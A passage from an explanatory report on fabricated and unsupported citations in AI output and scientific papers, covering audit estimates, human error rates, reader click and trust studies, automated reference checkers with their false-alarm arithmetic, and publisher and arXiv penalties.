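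The table applies three corrections to the *Lancet* figure, one after another. The first uses the audit's measured precision, and the other two rest on assumptions.

| *Lancet* figure | Per 10,000 papers | Zhao and colleagues' estimate is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 51.3 | 27 |
| After removing the 9% that are false alarms | 46.7 | 30 |
| If the unchecked references were as bad as the checked ones | 60.4 | 23 |
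| If the software also missed half of all fabricated references | 121 | 11 |

None of these comes close to explaining the full gap. Low recall alone could explain it only if the software had missed about 96 per cent of the fabricated references it checked.

The assumption about unchecked references is probably the weak point. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so fabricated references should be much more common among the 23 per cent of references (about 11.5 per paper) that the team left out. If the software missed half of the fabricated references it checked, a fabrication rate of about 1.1 per cent among the unchecked references would make the two audits agree. Topaz and colleagues describe the unchecked references as mostly websites, books and reports, but 1 per cent of them could still be fabricated.

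Zhao and colleagues' estimate may also be too high. If half the rise in unmatched titles since 2022 had a cause other than AI, their estimate would drop to about 690 per 10,000 papers, and only about 0.5 per cent of the unchecked references would need to be fabricated.

The teams may also have classified some references differently. The *Lancet* team used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to separate fabrications from badly worded titles of real papers. One reference gave the title "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" for a real paper with a much longer, differently worded title. The *Lancet* team considered this a probable reference error, but the reference could easily have failed Zhao and colleagues' title search.

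The *Nature* survey also suggests that the *Lancet* figure is too low, because the survey's rate of 1.6 per cent of publications is about seven times the *Lancet* team's share of papers for 2025. But the survey covered all fields, so it is not a direct test.

Researchers could test this directly by manually checking references that lack PubMed identifiers. If these references explain the gap, about 20 of 2,000 chosen at random from papers published in late 2025 should be fabricated. If they are fabricated no more often than the references the *Lancet* team checked, there should be none or one.

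### How often people get citations wrong

People made many citation errors before language models existed. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that checked whether medical texts represented their sources correctly. The studies covered 32,074 claims attributed to a source, published between 1984 and 2022. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9 per cent of the claims misrepresented the source in some way and 8.0 per cent did so seriously, and they found no improvement over the period.

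In one serious error, authors wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. A minor error was writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

These human error rates also vary widely. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere between 5 and 46 per cent. Some of the variation comes from the choice of denominator. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a rate of 25.4 per cent based on 28 studies. When they recalculated the rate for those studies in 2025, it was 17.0 per cent. Some of the studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, but authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, and each citation is another chance to make an error,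 so the new calculation divides by the estimated number of citations.

Baethge and Jergas don't cover mistakes in authors' names, page numbers and other details. CIDRAP's figure for mistakes in medical references, about a quarter, is the nearest available, but it doesn't separate kinds of error.

References to works that nobody can find existed before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 0.76 to 0.98 per cent of the conference papers they checked for each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61 per cent of those for 2025. A security paper from 2022 cites a work called "Heimdallr" that is not in the conference proceedings listed in the reference. Ordinary software can also spread errors. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for a real paper on image recognition, and Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on the conference-review site OpenReview produces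 that title.

Researchers who study citation errors can make them too. Naser writes that Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 citations from four models, while Linardon and colleagues write that the same team studied ten literature reviews written by GPT-3.5. Unless they mean different studies, at least one description is wrong.

### Fair and unfair comparisons with people

The fairest comparisons apply the same method to both kinds of text, as Jin and colleagues did when they ran one automated judge on chatbot answers and clinical guidelines. Any bias in the judge then affects both rates. Audits that use the same procedure on papers from before and after ChatGPT are also reasonably fair if the databases cover old and new papers equally well.

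The 16.9 per cent error rate for citations in medical papers written by people cannot fairly be compared with the 23 to 61 per cent of citations that an AI judge rejected in deep research reports. People checked the medical papers, while the AI judge counted uncertain cases as failures and may have seen only part of each page. The 16.9 per cent also includes citations to a review instead of the original study, which tests of AI tools usually accept if the review supports the claim. The rate of serious errors in the medical papers, 8.0 per cent, is closer to what most people would call an unsupported citation, but many tests of AI also count partly supported claims as failures.

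Comparing raw chatbot output with published papers is also unfair because published papers have been checked several times. The human equivalent of a chatbot's answer is an unchecked first draft, and none of these studies measured how many errors people make in first drafts.

### What a study needs to report

Readers can interpret a citation error rate, and compare it with others, only if the researchers report:

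- the product, version and date, whether search was on, and whether the product used it
- the full prompt, including whether the model could decline or give fewer references than requested
- how they chose the topics or papers
- the number of requests, refusals, references and affected papers, so that readers can calculate the rate in other ways
- the rule for each type of error, with results under a stricter and a looser version
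- how often the judge was right, both for the references it rejected and for those it accepted

Missing counts can make a result impossible to interpret. Naser reports a rate of 74.1 per cent on prompts for recent work and 55.0 per cent on prompts for foundational work, but an overall rate of 41.7 per cent. If these were the only prompts, the overall rate couldn't be lower than 55.0 per cent. His design included some additional prompts, which might explain the difference, but he doesn't give the number of references in each group.

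Researchers who check the references that a judge accepted need a sample large enough for the rate they are measuring. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references in published papers that their software had accepted, and found no invalid ones. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75 per cent, which would mean roughly 16,500 missed references, compared with the 739 they found. To show that the software had missed no more than it found, they would have had to check about 9,000 accepted references without finding an invalid one.

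## Which checks catch bad citations, and how many do they miss?

Readers rarely open the links in AI answers, so they miss most bad citations. Software does better at finding references that don't exist. In a comparison from July 2026, the most sensitive of five checkers caught 32 of 33 bad references, but it also flagged half of the good ones, so a person still has to sort the results. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes longer and needs more judgement. The preprint server arXiv and several conferences and publishers now penalise authors for fabricated references, but no one has shown that the penalties reduce fabrication.

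### How often readers open the links

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center studied a month of browsing records from 900 American adults. About 18 per cent of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1 per cent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an Overview.

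The figure of 1 per cent may be slightly low. The researchers reconstructed the search pages up to six weeks later, when the Overviews may have changed, and they counted only the first three links in each.

ChatGPT also sends few people to other websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside site after 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months. Many sessions involved no web search, so the rate must have been higher when ChatGPT gave links. But people probably made some of those visits to use a tool or buy something rather than to check a claim.

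People report clicking much more often than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links. If that third opened a link only one time in four, and nobody else ever did, the rate would still be about 8 per cent. The survey covered several countries and the browsing records only one, but a gap this large suggests that people overestimate how often they check.

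A year later, 42 per cent of people who got news from chatbots said they always or often clicked through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That figure comes from a survey, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), in which the most common reason for clicking was wanting more detail. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news.

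Even people asked to judge an answer may not look at its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but did not mention references. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a click rate of about 12 per cent and a mouse-hover rate of about 22 per cent. The students still gave most of the systems an average satisfaction rating above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but people who haven't been asked to judge accuracy probably check sources even less.

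### Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated how much they trusted it. Some saw the text without references, while others saw it with links that were either valid or deliberately broken, invalid or invented.

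Links raised participants' trust, and bad links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. It was larger among people without a college degree. Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were pages that a Google search had found for the answer. For others, they were random pages left over from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds of citation raised trust, but the random ones raised it less. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than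 answers with one.

The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants had to hover over one to see its address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 per cent). Anyone who didn't hover saw the same thing whether the citations were relevant or random, so the difference in trust must come from the few who looked or from chance differences between the groups. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10, a gap that could be due to chance). Checking therefore seems to remove the unearned trust that random citations add.

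*Search Arena* (2025) examined how citations affected users' votes between rival answers. It reports a coefficient of 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

People seem to be more discerning on questions about scientific literature. Users in *SciArena* (2025) preferred answers whose citations were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges favoured fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. A reader can see such a mismatch without opening a link, so this doesn't show that the judges checked the sources.

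Familiar outlet names may explain some of the misplaced trust. Nick Hagar of Northwestern University and colleagues interviewed 20 people who get news from AI and found that they scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN, often without clicking. Hagar told a panel, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), that some participants thought they could trust the AI's answer because they trusted CNN. This reasoning fails when the cited article doesn't contain the claim.

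### How an automated checker works

A reference checker splits each reference into fields, such as title, authors, journal, year and DOI, then searches bibliographic databases for a matching record. It flags the reference if it finds no record or if the fields differ too much from those in the record.

CheckIfExist, a free open-source checker, is typical. According to Badalova and Mayr, it accepts a PDF, a Word file or a single reference, and searches the large databases Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It labels each reference as verified, a partial match, a mismatch or suspicious. For suspicious references, another checker, RefChecker, also has a language model search the web for the cited work.

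The table gives the results for each of the five checkers in Badalova and Mayr's test, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) | 51% |
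| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) | 47% |

HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad references in this test. Its developer built it for papers in the format of the ACL language-technology conferences, and it may have parsed papers in other formats poorly. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the bad references.

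The sample is too small to rank the better checkers, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one of the three documents tested. The bad references also include corrupted ones and ones that misstate whether a work had been formally published, so the table doesn't show how well the checkers detect fabricated references alone.

Many false alarms start when the software misreads a PDF or can't handle a reference's formatting. Others come from faults in the databases, as did the seven suspicious but real references in Tay's test of two literature-search tools. Some works were listed under the title of an earlier version, some records had no DOI, and one title, "Cite Unseen", had lost its first word. Tay's checker flagged only 7 per cent of the references, far fewer than the five checkers in the table did. It looks up an identifier such as a DOI where there is one, which avoids much of the guesswork.

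Programs that detect AI-written prose are no substitute for these checkers, because they don't look up the references at all.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a very accurate checker can be wrong about most of the references it flags, because fabricated references are so rare. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references, of which 0.3 per cent are fabricated, close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central. If the checker catches 95 per cent of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones, it will flag 285 fabricated references and 997 real ones.

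| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 997 | 1,282 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,703 | 98,718 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 22 per cent of the flagged references are fabricated, so an editor who rejected papers because of a flag would be wrong more than three times out of four. The checker is still useful because it cuts the number of references that someone has to look up from 100,000 to 1,282 and misses only 15 fabrications.

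The same checker's flags are more likely to be right where fabrication is more common. If 3 per cent of the references were fabricated, it would raise 2,850 correct flags and 970 false ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be right. This is a reason to check manuscripts at submission, when they appear to contain more bad references than published papers do.

All five checkers had false-alarm rates well above 1 per cent. At the rates for CheckIfExist in the table, the publisher would get about 48,000 flags, of which about 280 would be correct. Large audits have had far lower false-alarm rates. Xu and colleagues' software wrongly flagged about 0.08 per cent of the references in published conference papers, if websites and other non-academic sources count as false alarms. The rate evidently depends as much on the documents and the matching rules as on the basic method.

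The largest screening of submissions described so far was for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. GPTZero's co-founder Alex Cui told Naddaf and Quill that GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references in the submitted papers and flagged 9,000 for human review. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but declined to say how many there were.

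Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how accurate the screening was. The checker in the example above would have raised about 8,970 flags on 700,000 references, and 1,995 of them would have been correct. A checker with fewer false alarms could also have raised about 9,000 flags if more of the references had been fabricated.

A second check can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another checker with the same error rates but independent errors re-examined the 1,282 flagged references, it would flag 271 of the fabricated ones again and only about ten real ones. In practice, many checkers search the same databases, so a real article in a small regional journal could fail both checks for the same reason. Having a person search the journal's own archive is a more independent check.

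Naddaf and Quill describe publishers that combine software and people. Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5 per cent of manuscripts, though some of these turn out not to be real problems. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. Alison Johnston, the political-science editor who rejected a quarter of one month's submissions, uses the plagiarism detector iThenticate to find references that only partly match published ones, then looks them up herself.

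### Why support is harder to check

A database can confirm that an article exists, but it usually holds only the bibliographic details and perhaps the abstract. Checking whether the article supports a claim requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall. The checker also has to work out exactly what the citation is meant to support, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim well enough. An article that reports a benefit in men under 50 partly supports a claim about adults, and two careful readers may disagree about whether that is sufficient.

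SemanticCite, a newer tool that Tay mentions, compares each claim with the full text of its source and classes it as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. Tay expects such methods to reduce the risk but sees no way to guarantee that a summary is faithful to its source.

Rarity is less of an obstacle here, because unsupported citations are much more common than fabricated references. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 11 per cent of claims in Google's AI Overviews were unsupported. At that rate, 1,000 claims would include 110 unsupported ones. A judge that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other claims would raise 99 correct flags and 89 false ones. A larger share of its flags would be correct than in the earlier example of the reference checker, even though its false-alarm rate is ten times as high. But each flag would take longer to resolve,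 because someone would have to read the source instead of looking up a title.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations a bigger problem than invented ones. He told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able even to detect these flaws.

### Preventing errors before they reach the reader

Developers can also build checks into the tool that writes the answer. In the literature-search tools that Tay describes, the model cites retrieved records only by labels such as R1 or R2. Ordinary code can reject a draft that contains an unknown label and have the model write another. Unlike the model, the code gives the same result every time, so it can block invented labels almost completely. A 2024 master's thesis that Tay cites tested four such tools on business research and found small errors in the details of some references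 but no fabricated ones.

This design treats the database as correct, so an invented work that has entered the database will pass. It also can't tell whether the model has described a paper accurately. If the model attributes a finding from R2 to R1, the citation will pass because both labels are valid. Further checks can catch that swap, but an overstated conclusion cited to the right paper is harder to catch.

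Software can repair references after the model has written them, as Rao and Callison-Burch did with records from Zotero. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report suggests that authors submit only DOIs and let publishers retrieve everything else. That would prevent wrong author lists and page numbers, but it could also disguise some fabrications. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-5's PubMed numbers all belonged to real articles, but most of those articles didn't support the claim. A publisher that filled in the details automatically would turn such a number into an accurate reference to the wrong paper.

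### The rules in 2026

arXiv has announced the most widely discussed penalty. Authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check text from a language model. According to Tay, the examples include hallucinated references, comments from the chatbot left in the text, and placeholder data that nobody replaced with real results. After the ban, authors can post a paper on arXiv only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, set out the policy in posts on X and in an interview with *Nature*, not on a formal page of arXiv's website.

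A hallucinated reference doesn't clearly meet the high standard of evidence, because it shows that the author didn't check the reference but not that a language model generated it.

Conferences and publishers differ in how strictly they treat fabricated references in submissions, as their representatives told Naddaf and Quill and Retraction Watch.

| Organisation | What happens to a submission with fabricated references |
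|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Rejected |
| Springer Nature | Withdrawn |
| Taylor & Francis | Returned to the author; usually rejected if there are more than a few or they affect the paper's integrity |
| Sage | Rejected, or revised if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | Minor issues raised with the author |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejected, with no resubmission |

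The last row covers Johnston's journal, which belongs to Taylor & Francis, so an individual editor can be much stricter than the publisher. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals.

Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026's final checks, made after papers had been accepted, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them. The organisers issued a statement on desk-rejecting such papers (rejecting them without review).

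Springer Nature corrects a published paper if the authors can document how the citation error arose, such as through a translation tool, and can show that the rest of the paper is reliable. Its research-integrity director, Chris Graf, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often reflect wider problems with the content. The publisher has retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist, according to Tay. The dentistry paper that miscited Guillaume Cabanac received only a correction.

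### Is a fabricated reference misconduct?

Resnik and Hosseini argue that whether an invented reference counts as research misconduct depends on how the paper uses it. In a laboratory study, the data are measurements and many of the references only give background, but in a literature review, the cited studies are the data. An author who includes a nonexistent study in a review has therefore reported nonexistent data, which is fabrication in the usual sense of research misconduct. Naddaf and Quill summarise the argument as applying to reviews and to bibliometric studies (statistical studies of publications) when the invented references directly support the findings.

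Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes intent, and that an author's institution, not the journal, decides whether a case meets it. An author might ask a chatbot to format a reference list and not notice that it has altered some entries. In a review, that could leave invented studies among the data even though the author didn't intend to deceive anyone. This would be serious under a test based on the role of the reference, but a test based on intent might clear the author. The main disagreement about such cases is whether failing to check is bad enough to count as misconduct.

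Several commenters under Retraction Watch's report say that a fabricated reference justifies retraction, because citing a nonexistent work proves that the author never read it. Another replies that authors have long cited real papers after glancing at the abstract, or left out work that contradicts them, and that journals don't retract every paper for it. The reply shows that journals are inconsistent, but it doesn't make a fabricated reference less serious. It may equally be a reason to treat the older practices more strictly.

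Retraction is a separate decision, and journals can retract a paper without finding anyone guilty. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors are responsible for everything in their papers and that retractions would make others check more carefully. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. He told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when only one or two incidental references are fabricated. Hosseini wants a public correction even when the findings are unaffected.

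Automatic retraction would also depend on reliable detection, and about one in eleven of the references that the *Lancet* audit classed as fabricated is probably a false alarm. A journal that retracted every paper with a flagged reference, without a manual check, would retract some papers that had nothing wrong with them. A careful manual check would largely remove this problem, but the journal would still have to decide whether one invented background reference justifies retracting an otherwise sound study.

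### Is there evidence that the rules work?

No one has compared the rate of fabricated references before and after a journal, conference or preprint server adopted a penalty. arXiv's ban is too recent for its effect to show in the audits, which end in early 2026 at the latest.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Journals kept most of the invented references in the bioRxiv preprints they published, and by February 2026 publishers had acted on fewer than 2 per cent of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. The main sign that screening works comes from Grounded AI, which reports a tenfold gap between problem references in submissions and in published papers. Some of that gap could come from journals rejecting weak papers for other reasons.

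The ACL result shows that a dedicated check can find bad references that reviewers missed. It also shows that more than 100 papers had references their authors hadn't checked well enough, even though researchers in the field had already published warnings about the problem. A penalty can deter authors only if they expect someone to check. To measure whether a penalty deters them, a conference would need to run the same checker on all its submissions each year, confirm the flags by hand, and publish how many papers it checked and how many had fabricated references. ICLR's organisers have already done the checking, but they haven't released the number of confirmed cases.
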